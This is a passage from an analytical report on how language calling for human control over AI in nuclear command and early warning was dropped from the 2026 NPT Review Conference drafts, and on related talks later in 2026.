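According to the comparison, Rev.2 also dropped the two examples of danger, entanglement and interference. The United Nations confirms that both were in the zero draft and absent from the last one, but does not say when they were removed. Without them, the paragraph would have called for discussions on the risks of AI without identifying any. In their place, Rev.2 reportedly added a wish to "maximize the potential benefits" of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. The Stockholm Initiative had asked the parties to explore those benefits, and the phrase placed no obligation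 on the nuclear-weapon states.

| Draft | Date and paragraph | What people were to control | Technologies named | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May, paragraph 61 | Nuclear weapons | Emerging technologies | Entanglement of forces; interference with communications and command |
| Rev.1 | 13 May, paragraph 60 | Decisions to employ nuclear weapons (unconfirmed) | Emerging technologies, AI in particular | Entanglement and interference (unconfirmed) |
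| Rev.2 | 17 May, paragraph 59 | Decisions to employ nuclear weapons (unconfirmed) | Emerging technologies, AI in particular (unconfirmed wording) | None (unconfirmed) |

Another part of Rev.2 might have done more about the dangers of AI, although it did not mention AI. Elbahtimy reports that the draft urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including keeping their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The comparison shows that the measures also included procedures to give leaders more time to decide, and so to question a machine's warning. These were only suggestions, however, and the comparison shows that they were "without prejudice to national security".

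### The open debate stops short of the paragraph

On Monday 18 May, Do Hung Viet began a reading of Rev.2 in open plenary, starting with the preamble. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning meeting, he had decided not to convene the Drafting Committee because nobody had been nominated to chair it. He asked delegations for concrete proposals on the text and limited national statements to five minutes.

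The UN produced its transcripts with speech-recognition software, and when delegates spoke Russian or Chinese, the transcripts record the interpreter's English. One transcript has "MPT" instead of "NPT". Proposed wording changes are usually clear because delegates read them slowly or repeated them, but the exact phrasing of arguments is less certain.

Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, said the President's successive texts offered the most viable path to consensus. Japan thanked him for the new draft and supported its opening paragraphs. China said it was still waiting for instructions from Beijing and that the text was some distance from consensus. It thought delegations would have to delete parts of the text and set aside their disputes. Iran complained that the draft gave too little priority to disarmament and too much emphasis to non-compliance.

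The afternoon meeting was also slow. United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), its transcript, shows delegates debating whether a sentence on peaceful uses of nuclear energy should say "in conformity with" the treaty, and with which of its articles. Australia, Germany and Japan wanted that wording in at least one paragraph, while Brazil, Egypt and Iran resisted attaching conditions to a right that the treaty already recognises. The two meetings ended before delegates had finished the preamble, Elbahtimy reports, and the human-control paragraph was another 58 operative paragraphs away.

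The next day the conference went into private session. Reaching Critical Will's *The Arts of Transparency and Compromise* (2026) says that some states parties, which it does not name, had asked to close the meeting. The UN stopped broadcasting, and non-governmental and international organisations had to stay outside. Any bargaining over human control on 19 and 20 May therefore took place without observers.

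Delegations had discussed the wording in public mainly at an earlier stage, in Main Committee I, when they commented on the zero draft and Rev.1. Some of the negotiation was private even then. Reaching Critical Will notes that civil society could not attend the subsidiary bodies or the talks with the committee chairs and the President. Do Hung Viet also said he had drawn on written comments when he prepared Rev.2. A government could therefore have objected to the paragraph privately, either in these closed meetings or in writing.

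### One false warning under each wording

Suppose that satellites detect bright flashes of sunlight reflected from clouds over a rival's missile fields. An AI system discards some of the signals as noise, mistakes the others for missile launches and calculates where the missiles will land. It then recommends a counterstrike on the rival's remaining launchers. The president, who has ten minutes to decide, receives only the conclusion, a confidence score and the recommendation from his officers, and orders the strike.

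Under the zero draft, the government could say that it had kept control over its nuclear weapons, because no missile was launched without the president's order. A critic could reply that this control was not "effective", since the president could not see which signals the software had discarded or why it had treated the rest as reliable. The text supports both readings and contains no definition or procedure for settling the argument, so the government could keep the system and claim to comply.

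The proposed amendment would have shifted the focus to the president's decision. The system passes that test more easily because a person plainly makes the decision and is free to refuse. But the amendment kept the word "effective" and would have made the nuclear-weapon states responsible for ensuring that human control was effective. Other parties could then have asked each of those states how long its leader would have to decide and whether anyone could check the software's work in that time, though they could not have forced an answer.

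The system would satisfy the Biden–Xi affirmation because the president made the decision. If the comparison quotes Rev.1 and Rev.2 correctly, the system would probably satisfy them for the same reason.

The TPNW states had asked for "full" human control and oversight of command, control and communications, which include the warning software. The president's final order alone would not satisfy them. The government would also have to show that people controlled the filtering, for example by letting officers inspect the raw signals, compare them with radar data and overrule the software before its warning reached the president. If nobody could do this in the time available, the system would not meet the requirement. An AI filter that officers could check and overrule might meet it, so the wording would not necessarily ban AI from early warning.

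On any natural reading, the narrower wording in Rev.1 and Rev.2 would still rule out software that launched the counterstrike automatically unless the president stopped it within five minutes. The president could intervene, but the machine would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-weapon state proposes such a system, however, and the narrower wording would mainly have repeated what China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already affirmed. The TPNW states' wording would also have covered how those four states handle warnings.

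### Whether Russia stood alone

Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia "alone had opposed" the language on AI in nuclear command and control in the earlier drafts. Rauf, a former IAEA official, compared the later drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna, so he may have heard about delegations' private objections. He says that Russia insisted on language "so hedged as to be meaningless", but he quotes neither the Russian proposal nor the reasons for it.

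Russia's public comments on other paragraphs are the best guide to its thinking. On 18 May it asked Do Hung Viet to remove a reference to a nuclear disarmament regime, because in its view the treaty establishes only a non-proliferation regime. It wanted another paragraph to refer to obligations under the treaty and omit disarmament-related commitments. In the dispute over peaceful uses, it argued that any addition to the treaty's language would be "an interpretation of obligations", and that anyone who wanted one might have to revise the treaty.

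The same reasoning would count against a paragraph on human control, which the treaty does not require. It also fits Belousov's statement in the general debate that the treaty was Russia's only legal benchmark on disarmament. But Russia did not apply this test consistently. On the same morning it accepted a preambular paragraph declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which is not in the treaty either. Russia had already agreed to those words in the five leaders' joint statement of January 2022. It had made no comparable statement on human control, which may explain its objection better than legal principle does.

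Rauf's claim that Russia alone objected is harder to accept. When Elbahtimy analysed the removal of the human-control language on 21 May, he wrote that it would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI". He used the plural but named no country. He may have been describing a general attitude, since the drafts contained no binding constraints, but his account does not support the claim of a single objector. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia objected to several parts of Rev.1, including the word "norm" in a sentence on nuclear testing, which it found too "abstract". The Association mentions no objection to the AI paragraph from Russia or anyone else.

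The published accounts of the drafting do not quote China, France, the United Kingdom or the United States on the paragraph either. Rev.1, as quoted in the comparison, went no further than the pledge the three Western states had restated on 1 May. They had more reason to dislike the zero draft, which referred to control over the weapons "at all times" without limiting this to actions they considered critical. They had voted against a similarly broad demand in the General Assembly in 2025. Rauf does not say which of the earlier drafts he means, so he could be right about Rev.1 and Rev.2 even if other states had resisted the zero draft.

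China's position is the least certain. The narrower wording was nearly the same as what Xi had affirmed with Biden, and China had no obvious reason to block it. But on 18 May China advised deleting disputed material, which would have covered any paragraph that another state opposed, including this one. China could have preferred to drop the paragraph for the sake of agreement even if it had no objection of its own.

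Russia probably objected, since Rauf says so plainly and the objection fits Russia's record. There is no proof that any other nuclear-weapon state privately shared the objection. Under the consensus rule, one firm objection was enough to block the text, so the other four never had to say publicly whether they would have accepted it.

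## How the paragraph was removed and what the last draft said, 21 and 22 May

Do Hung Viet removed the language on human control in Rev.3, which he circulated overnight on 20–21 May. Rev.3 had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in Rev.2. On emerging technologies, it kept only a general phrase about discussing them, which also appeared a day later in Rev.4, the last draft. The conference adopted neither text. The main dispute at the end was over a sentence on Iran, and no published account gives AI as a reason for the failure to adopt a text.

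### Rev.3, 21 May

According to Elbahtimy, Do Hung Viet shortened the text after two days of closed talks. He merged themes that appeared in both the preamble and the operative part, cut long lists of conventions and initiatives, and reduced the preamble from 19 paragraphs to 7. Earlier drafts were declarations, but he worded Rev.3 so that the parties would "decide to" take the actions that followed, on the authority of Article VIII of the treaty and a 1995 decision on the review process.

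Rev.3 was firmer in form but weaker on risk reduction. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, while Rev.3 asked them only to "explore voluntary measures" and added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". That qualification resembles China's argument in Main Committee I that no single approach to transparency suits every nuclear-weapon state. Rev.3 also dropped the reference to human control and instead included "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of risk-reduction topics.

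Do Hung Viet presented the draft on Thursday morning. According to the transcript in United Nations' *(15th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), he conceded that it did not address every issue of the past four weeks. He asked delegations to consider whether they could accept each paragraph rather than how to improve it. He ruled out another paragraph-by-paragraph reading but remained available for private consultations. A government that wanted to restore the sentence on human control would have had to go against his request in private, with one day left. No published account reports that any government tried.

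The AI language was removed in Rev.3. Elbahtimy quoted the replacement phrase from that draft on the day it appeared, and the United Nations quotes the same phrase from Rev.4. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) also lists the notable deletions between Rev.3 and Rev.4, and human control is not among them. Rauf can be read as dating the removal a day later, because he mentions it in a passage about what the final version left out, but he was probably summing up what had disappeared since the earlier drafts. Rauf and Elbahtimy call the last draft "CRP.4", but it is the same text that Do Hung Viet identified as CRP.2/Rev.4.

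### What Rev.4 said about technology

The secretariat circulated Rev.4 around midnight on 21 May. It was eight pages long, down from 13 in the zero draft. According to the United Nations, its passages on risk reduction covered confidence-building, crisis communications, contacts between armed forces, discussions of emerging technologies, and voluntary measures against miscalculation and misperception.

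No published quotation from Rev.4 or summary of it names AI or quantum technology, and Rauf writes that the AI language was entirely gone. The UN's press release on the closing day names AI as a destabilising technology in its introduction, but not in its description of the draft. The reported wording of all five drafts does not mention quantum computing.

The surviving phrase would have required very little of governments. As reported, it did not specify who should hold the discussions, where, or what they should produce. Since "emerging technologies" also covers hypersonic missiles and cyber tools, governments could have satisfied it without discussing AI. After four weeks of negotiation, the text on this subject was again close to the half-sentence on dialogue in the failed draft from the previous conference, in 2022.

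Even the narrow wording attributed to Rev.2 would have ruled out a fully automatic counterstrike, but nothing in the reported text of Rev.4 would have. The deletion would not have changed how any nuclear-weapon state runs its arsenal today, but it removed the one standard by which other parties could have judged a future change of policy.

Rev.4 also weakened a procedure that delegations could have used to ask about AI. Under Rev.3, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have faced a session on its national report at Review Conferences, and UNODA would have collected questions from other parties in advance. A delegation could have asked, for example, how officers check a warning that software has filtered. Rev.4 limited the arrangement to the next review cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary". Elbahtimy thinks this probably meant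 excluding international organisations and civil society, in which case they would not have heard the answers to any questions about AI.

### Other language that fell or survived

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Rev.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A call for it in the zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2 | Absent, as in Rev.3 |
| No first use | A call for declarations, until Rev.2 | Absent |
| New START | A call in Rev.2 for Russia and the United States to keep to its limits voluntarily | Absent, as in Rev.3 |
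| Nuclear sharing | Concern at first; in Rev.3, only a note that discussion continues | Absent |
| North Korea | A paragraph on denuclearisation, still in Rev.3 | Absent |
| Zaporizhzhia plant | The IAEA's safety principles, still in Rev.3 | Absent |
| Humanitarian consequences | Consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Consequences of "nuclear war" |
| Attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities | A call for "maximum restraint", with a mention of the attacks on Iran | A stronger call on all parties to refrain, with no mention of Iran |
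| Nuclear testing | Support for the test-ban treaty | Support for the test-ban treaty, without the earlier reference to a norm against testing |
| TPNW | A factual reference | A factual reference |

The AI paragraph was removed along with other text, much of which would have limited or criticised what the nuclear-weapon states do with their arsenals. According to the United Nations, the cuts also included criticism of modernisation and expansion, and moratoriums on producing fissile material. The last draft also weakened the wording on commitments from earlier conferences. Rauf notes that the parties would have "recalled" those of 1995, 2000 and 2010, which earlier drafts had reaffirmed.

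Still, opposition from a nuclear-weapon state did not always remove a passage. The United States tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the large majority of states behind the treaty prevented this. Rev.4 underscored the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and to uphold their moratoriums on testing. The factual mention of the TPNW in Rev.1 also survived, although France and the United States had rejected even that. Human control had many supporters, but no account describes a comparable effort to keep it in the text.

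### Why the sentence on human control went

The most direct evidence suggests that Russia was responsible for the removal. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, an APLN commentary by Sethi and Samudra, says that Russia objected to the AI reference as unnecessary and that the text then disappeared. It lists Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement among those who had endorsed some version of the reference. Cambodia had stressed that no government can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. By "unnecessary", Russia might have meant that it saw no need to promise what it already does, or that the subject had no place in an NPT text. The second reading fits Russia's insistence that the treaty is its only legal benchmark on disarmament.

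Rauf also names Russia, and neither Rauf nor the APLN commentary identifies another objector. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the loss of the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia to apparent Russian objections, so Do Hung Viet was evidently willing to drop paragraphs to satisfy Russia. But neither Rauf nor the APLN commentary quotes the Russian statement on human control at any length or shows that Do Hung Viet deleted the sentence because of it.

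Some observers blame the nuclear-weapon states as a group. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the text. In Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball accuses them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics". Princeton SGS, which had held the side event on emerging technologies, mentions reports that some nuclear-armed states and their allies pressed other delegations to change positions and retract statements. These accounts are good evidence of pressure on the disarmament text in general, but none of them mentions the paragraph on human control.

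Sethi and Samudra do make that connection, and conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a "bargaining chip". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which is Russia's objection and these states' refusal to support the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had little reason to withhold a weaker version of the pledge they had repeated on 1 May.

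There is no sign that they defended it either. The three issued a joint statement on 21 May, hours after Rev.3 appeared. The passages that Flatoff and Kimball quote encourage multilateral talks on strategic stability, concrete measures to reduce risk and better monitoring of nuclear tests, but do not mention human control.

A third possibility is that Do Hung Viet cut the sentence because he wanted a short text, though length alone is a poor explanation. The open reading of Rev.2 had stalled in the preamble, and Elbahtimy argues that taking paragraphs in order prevents the trading across subjects that produces agreement. Kimball praised the decision to keep the document short, concentrate on principles and avoid several of the hardest issues. But human control could have been added in a few words to a list that included crisis communications and military contacts. Do Hung Viet kept the topic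 of emerging technologies and deleted the commitment, which suggests that the commitment was the problem.

Do Hung Viet most likely dropped the sentence because Russia's objection had made it contentious, and he was dropping contentious material unless its supporters insisted on it. The other four nuclear-weapon states may have been content with its removal, but there is little evidence that any of them opposed the sentence.

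### The sentence on Iran

Only paragraph 15 of Rev.4 was in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed. The blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (soldierofthepen, 2026) reproduces it beside the earlier versions. Most of the paragraph dealt with compliance in general, but it ended by emphasising that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids every non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them, so the reference to Iran would have added little to its obligations, and the dispute was over naming one state.

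The zero draft expressed concern at the IAEA Board of Governors' finding that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and it noted the grave concerns that states had expressed about the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Both passages were gone by Rev.4. A separate paragraph strongly urged all parties not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities, but it did not name the country whose facilities had been attacked, so the text mentioned Iran only as a country that might seek nuclear weapons.

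Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball, on condition of anonymity, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of the passage on the attacks. At the closing meeting, the US representative said his delegation had been "prepared to join" a consensus on Rev.4 and that Iran had held the treaty's members hostage. Iran's representative spoke of 168 students killed in their classrooms on 28 February, at the start of what he called the second American and Israeli war of aggression in less than eight months. He accused the attackers of using the conference to distort reality.

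Do Hung Viet could have put the text to the conference anyway, but this would probably have forced Iran to object in public if the sentence stayed in, or the United States if it was removed. On Friday morning he told delegates that Rev.4 would not achieve consensus and suspended the meeting for more consultations. According to Elbahtimy, the plenary resumed at about five in the afternoon. Do Hung Viet then announced that he would not put the document forward for adoption, which Rauf reports China had suggested.

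AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) covered his press conference that evening, where he maintained that "no one blocked consensus" but called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure. Flatoff and Kimball quote him as saying he wanted to preserve his neutrality. Because he never asked for a decision, nobody had to object formally, and it is impossible to know whether Iran would have been alone in objecting.

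A deal on Iran might not have been enough for the conference to adopt the final text. Do Hung Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section, and Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) notes that many delegations criticised the text in their closing remarks. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to it even among the treaty's traditional supporters. None of these accounts of the collapse mentions AI. A deal on Iran would not have brought human control back into the text, and could have led the conference to adopt a text without it.

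### The status of Rev.4

Rev.4 is a proposal that the conference President circulated and then declined to submit for adoption. The parties did not agree to it, so it creates no legal or political commitment, and a lawyer cannot cite it as the parties' shared understanding of the treaty.

Deleting the reference to human control has no legal effect, for the same reason. The deletion does not permit anyone to automate a launch decision, and it does not withdraw the promises that four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already made.

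The text is still evidence of what some governments would have accepted. The United States said it had been ready to join a consensus on it. Russia regretted that Do Hung Viet had not submitted it and, in words Rauf quotes, called it "a serious compromise". Both would apparently have accepted a reference to discussing emerging technologies. Future drafters can learn little from this about human control, except that at least one of the five nuclear-weapon states preferred a text without it.

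### Closing speeches and decisions

The United Nations' and Rauf's summaries of the closing speeches do not mention AI, though a delegation may have raised it in a passage they left out. In the reported passages, governments that had argued for human control spoke about other losses. Mexico, which had proposed the General Assembly's resolution, objected to the new wording on humanitarian consequences as an attempt to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". South Korea deplored the absence of even a simple message to North Korea. Do Hung Viet hoped that the parties would reinvigorate the treaty as "a central tool in addressing modern threats", but he did not name any technology.

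The conference did adopt a procedural report, which records its officers, participants, finances and documents. The transcript in United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) shows delegates approving it section by section on Friday morning. The report includes a footnote for the four states that had dissociated themselves from Iran's election as a vice-president. Delegates also asked UNODA for information that could help the five nuclear-weapon states agree how to divide their share of the costs.

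In the closing meeting, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs of Rev.4, on strengthening the review process, as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal. Russia rejected it, and China argued that the conference could not pick one part from a package. Do Hung Viet found no consensus, so the planned sessions on the nuclear-weapon states' national reports lapsed as well.

The next Review Conference will be in New York in 2031. Rauf gives the year as 2030, which the Netherlands had proposed on behalf of 31 states. The proposal would have made up some of the pandemic delay and cut the preparatory sessions from three to two, but it did not win consensus, and the transcript records the decision for 2031. Preparatory sessions will take place in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, in Geneva in 2029 and in New York in 2030. The Vienna session will be the first formal opportunity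 for the NPT parties to return to AI.

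## Human control of nuclear weapons in other talks, June to December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the parties to the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Do Hung Viet had removed this demand from his draft in May. No nuclear-armed state helped to write the December text. Between May and December, Mexico continued to promote limits on AI, UN members discussed military AI in Geneva, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI in Shenzhen. Specialists disagreed about where governments should take the subject next.

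### The TPNW's first Review Conference

The TPNW's parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes their final declaration. In it, they warned that nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if governments build AI and other new technologies into the systems they use for early warning, command and communication. They also asked the nuclear states to ensure human control.

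The mention of early warning is useful because General Assembly resolution 80/23 refers to command, control and communications, and a government could argue that this doesn't cover the satellites and radars that detect missiles. But the parties named early warning when they described the danger. Their demand, as the Associated Press reports it, is for human control of the weapons, and a government could claim to meet that while software filtered its warning data without human checks. At the NPT conference in April, the TPNW states had asked for human control and oversight of the command systems. They may have meant the same in December, since Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, an analysis on a personal website, reports that they raised AI alongside resolution 80/23, which calls for human control and oversight of those systems.

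The declaration addresses more states than any NPT text could. The TPNW parties addressed India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as well as the five nuclear-weapon states, whereas even the strongest wording proposed in May would have applied to those five at most.

According to Perera, the 75 parties adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Another 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers, bringing the total to 147 of the UN's 193 members. Mabhongo took the turnout as a sign of growing interest in the nuclear threat. It does not necessarily mean that support for human control grew in 2026, because states can attend without endorsing the declaration, and the 75 parties are far fewer than the 118 governments that had voted for resolution 80/23 a year earlier.

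All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so none of them has accepted the declaration. Their absence largely explains why 75 governments could agree on a sentence that the NPT parties could not, since none of the governments present would have had to change or explain a nuclear command system.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. She cited a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims, both within days of the conference. These may show that the treaty can put pressure on the two governments over past harm, but neither concerns how they command their nuclear weapons today.

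Perera reports that the TPNW parties made their 15-expert Scientific Advisory Group permanent. The group could study AI in warning and command systems, but it would have to rely largely on public information because the states that own these systems do not take part in the treaty. The NPT has no comparable body. The TPNW parties will next meet from 27 November to 1 December 2028 under the presidency of Indonesia, which had backed human control at the NPT conference.

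At the Nuclear Ban Forum, an event held ahead of the conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto spoke about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the forum heard a warning that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. A promise that a human will make the decision does not address this loss of time.

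### The General Assembly and the Geneva talks

Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reported on 3 November that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, had said his country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. The First Committee's session was under way or just ending when he spoke.

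Velasco's description is broader than the 2025 resolution in one way and narrower in another. "Weapons of mass destruction" normally includes chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. But he spoke only of decisions on use, while the resolution calls for human control and oversight of the whole command system. He may have simplified the policy for the press, so the remark is weak evidence that Mexico had narrowed its position.

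It also does not show how other governments voted. The last confirmed vote on AI in nuclear command was in December 2025, and there is no firm evidence that any of the nine states that opposed the resolution then has changed its position.

The Assembly's broader resolution on military AI did lead to a new meeting, an "informal exchange" among governments and non-governmental organisations that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, probably had this meeting in mind, among others, when she told reporters in April that AI in nuclear command was coming up on other platforms. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the UN discussions as an addition to the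 several forums governments already had for norms on military AI.

In an informal exchange, governments compare views without negotiating a text, which makes it easier for them to attend but also to leave without promising anything. This exchange also covered much more than nuclear weapons, including the use of AI to find and select conventional targets. Russia and the United States had both opposed the resolution that led to it, as Klare reported in 2025.

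A third set of UN talks dealt with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In November the participants agreed to develop rules by 2028, but made no firm commitment to restrain the weapons. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. Russia had also objected to the AI language at the NPT conference, so moving the subject to another negotiation does not necessarily avoid Russian opposition.

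Rules on autonomous weapons would not settle the question of human control over nuclear weapons in any case. A ban on machines that choose whom to attack might not cover software that wrongly reports an incoming attack, because that software is not a weapon and selects no target. Some governments are also evidently willing to call for limits on autonomous weapons but not to tell nuclear-armed states how to run their command systems. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records 45 more votes for that resolution than were cast for resolution 80/23 on nuclear command systems.

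### What Trump and Xi said

Trump left Beijing in May without a Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons. He told reporters that Xi had given "a very positive response" to the idea of "denuclearization" and that the two would meet three more times in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

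The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

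None of these formulas, as reported, mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's would cover them by implication, because an order to launch a nuclear missile is a military decision, but it would also cover many other decisions, such as which building to bomb or which ship to track. The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who passes on a machine's recommendation without checking it is involved in the decision but controls very little of it.

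China's formula is even broader and could refer to AI systems of every kind, including civilian ones that their developers fail to control. A government could endorse it without having thought about nuclear command. Unlike Bessent's version, as reported, it uses the word "control". Combining that word with the American reference to military decisions would give human control over military decisions, but neither government is known to have put that in writing.

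The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi therefore remains the more useful precedent for drafting a nuclear text. It explicitly mentions nuclear weapons, both governments affirmed the same sentence, and the General Assembly later quoted it. Neither government withdrew it at the Shenzhen talks, which showed that a US administration opposed to global governance of AI was willing to discuss limits directly with China.

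Changes in China's forces make the missing details more important. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, China has advanced its launch-on-warning systems and begun to keep some silo-based missiles at a higher level of readiness. SIPRI sees a possible shift towards an "early warning counter strike strategy". A leader who plans to fire before incoming missiles land cannot check the warning against what has happened on the ground, so he depends much more on sensors and the software that interprets them than a leader who waits. A promise covering only his final decision would leave out those sensors and that software, where an error could do the most harm.

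### Later judgements of the NPT conference

The most direct criticism of the conference's work on AI appeared in October. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", despite a growing debate over the dangers. This is correct about the outcome, since the parties adopted no text and the last draft had only a general phrase about emerging technologies. It is too sweeping as a description of the four weeks, because three drafts called for human control, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their pledge and applied it to AI by name.

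Sethi and Samudra write in the APLN commentary that the surrounding text changed between drafts. The early drafts treated risk reduction as a step that would eventually lead to the elimination of nuclear weapons, but by the last one it had become "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that campaigns for disarmament, objected that this could allow the nuclear-weapon states to set new conditions. Its members did not want the duty to disarm to depend on a "speculative state of so-called strategic stability".

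The change matters for AI because the surviving phrase on emerging technologies appeared among these risk-reduction measures. United Nations coverage likewise describes the last draft as placing more emphasis on strategic risk reduction. Governments that already suspected that risk reduction was replacing disarmament had another reason to care little about the phrase. The nuclear-weapon states could also have decided that conditions were not yet right for the discussions it mentioned.

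Do Hung Viet told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting on 2 June that the failure was "disappointing, but it was not surprising". He said the growing attractiveness of nuclear weapons had weakened efforts to reduce risk, and he wanted a broader international understanding of "risk" and sustained dialogue among the nuclear-weapon states. The association's published summary does not mention AI, though a broader idea of risk could easily include it. If he is right about the cause, better drafting on AI would have made little difference in May.

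### Kimball's case for going beyond a promise

Daryl Kimball, the association's director, made a fuller argument on 14 July at a meeting of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. He said that AI in nuclear operations would probably make miscalculation more likely, because people would lose effective control over decisions on nuclear use. He did not expect people to hand these decisions to machines deliberately. He quoted a 2021 US government commission on AI, which expected the way armed forces find and strike targets to change. Data now passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commission foresaw a network in which software combines data from many sensors and sends its conclusions to people and machines at once.

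In the older series, each person can stop and question what he has received, but a web has fewer points where this can happen, even if a human still gives the final order. Kimball was also concerned that AI-driven speed could put the plans officers prepare long before a crisis beyond proper human oversight. He noted that in October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces had welcomed AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Such integration could bring software designed for conventional war closer to nuclear decisions.

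He returned to the subject in September. In Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball called the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. He proposed several steps:

- The major nuclear-armed states would formally commit themselves to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement.
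- Their experts would discuss automated "firebreaks", safeguards built into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.
- They would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.
- They would agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

On its own, the commitment resembles the narrower wording attributed to the second and third NPT drafts, and would do as little about a false warning. The other steps would do more. Ending prompt retaliation would give a leader time to discover the mistake, and a firebreak might prevent a faulty assessment from setting off further automated actions. But nobody outside the country could easily verify that a firebreak existed or worked, and a government would be reluctant to reveal enough of its command system to prove it.

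Kimball warned that autonomous weapons using AI for targeting could strike a country's nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and wrote that India had launched "such an attack" against Pakistan in 2025. But his association's summary of the SIPRI yearbook describes conventional strikes on sites that housed parts of Pakistan's nuclear programme, and does not mention AI or autonomous weapons. The episode shows that a conventional war can include attacks on nuclear sites, but not that AI caused this one.

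In November the Arms Control Association's magazine published a feature, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), whose summary similarly argues that agreements between states have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. That is considerably more than the TPNW parties asked for a month later or any NPT draft would have required.

### The dispute over the right forum

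António Guterres made the clearest call for the NPT to take up AI when he told delegates in April that the treaty had to deal with the link between nuclear weapons and new technologies. Schiff and Ashtakala had argued in January that the NPT could not ignore these technologies, though they focused mainly on inspections and civil nuclear power. Members of the Stockholm Initiative had addressed their recommendations on AI to the Review Conference.

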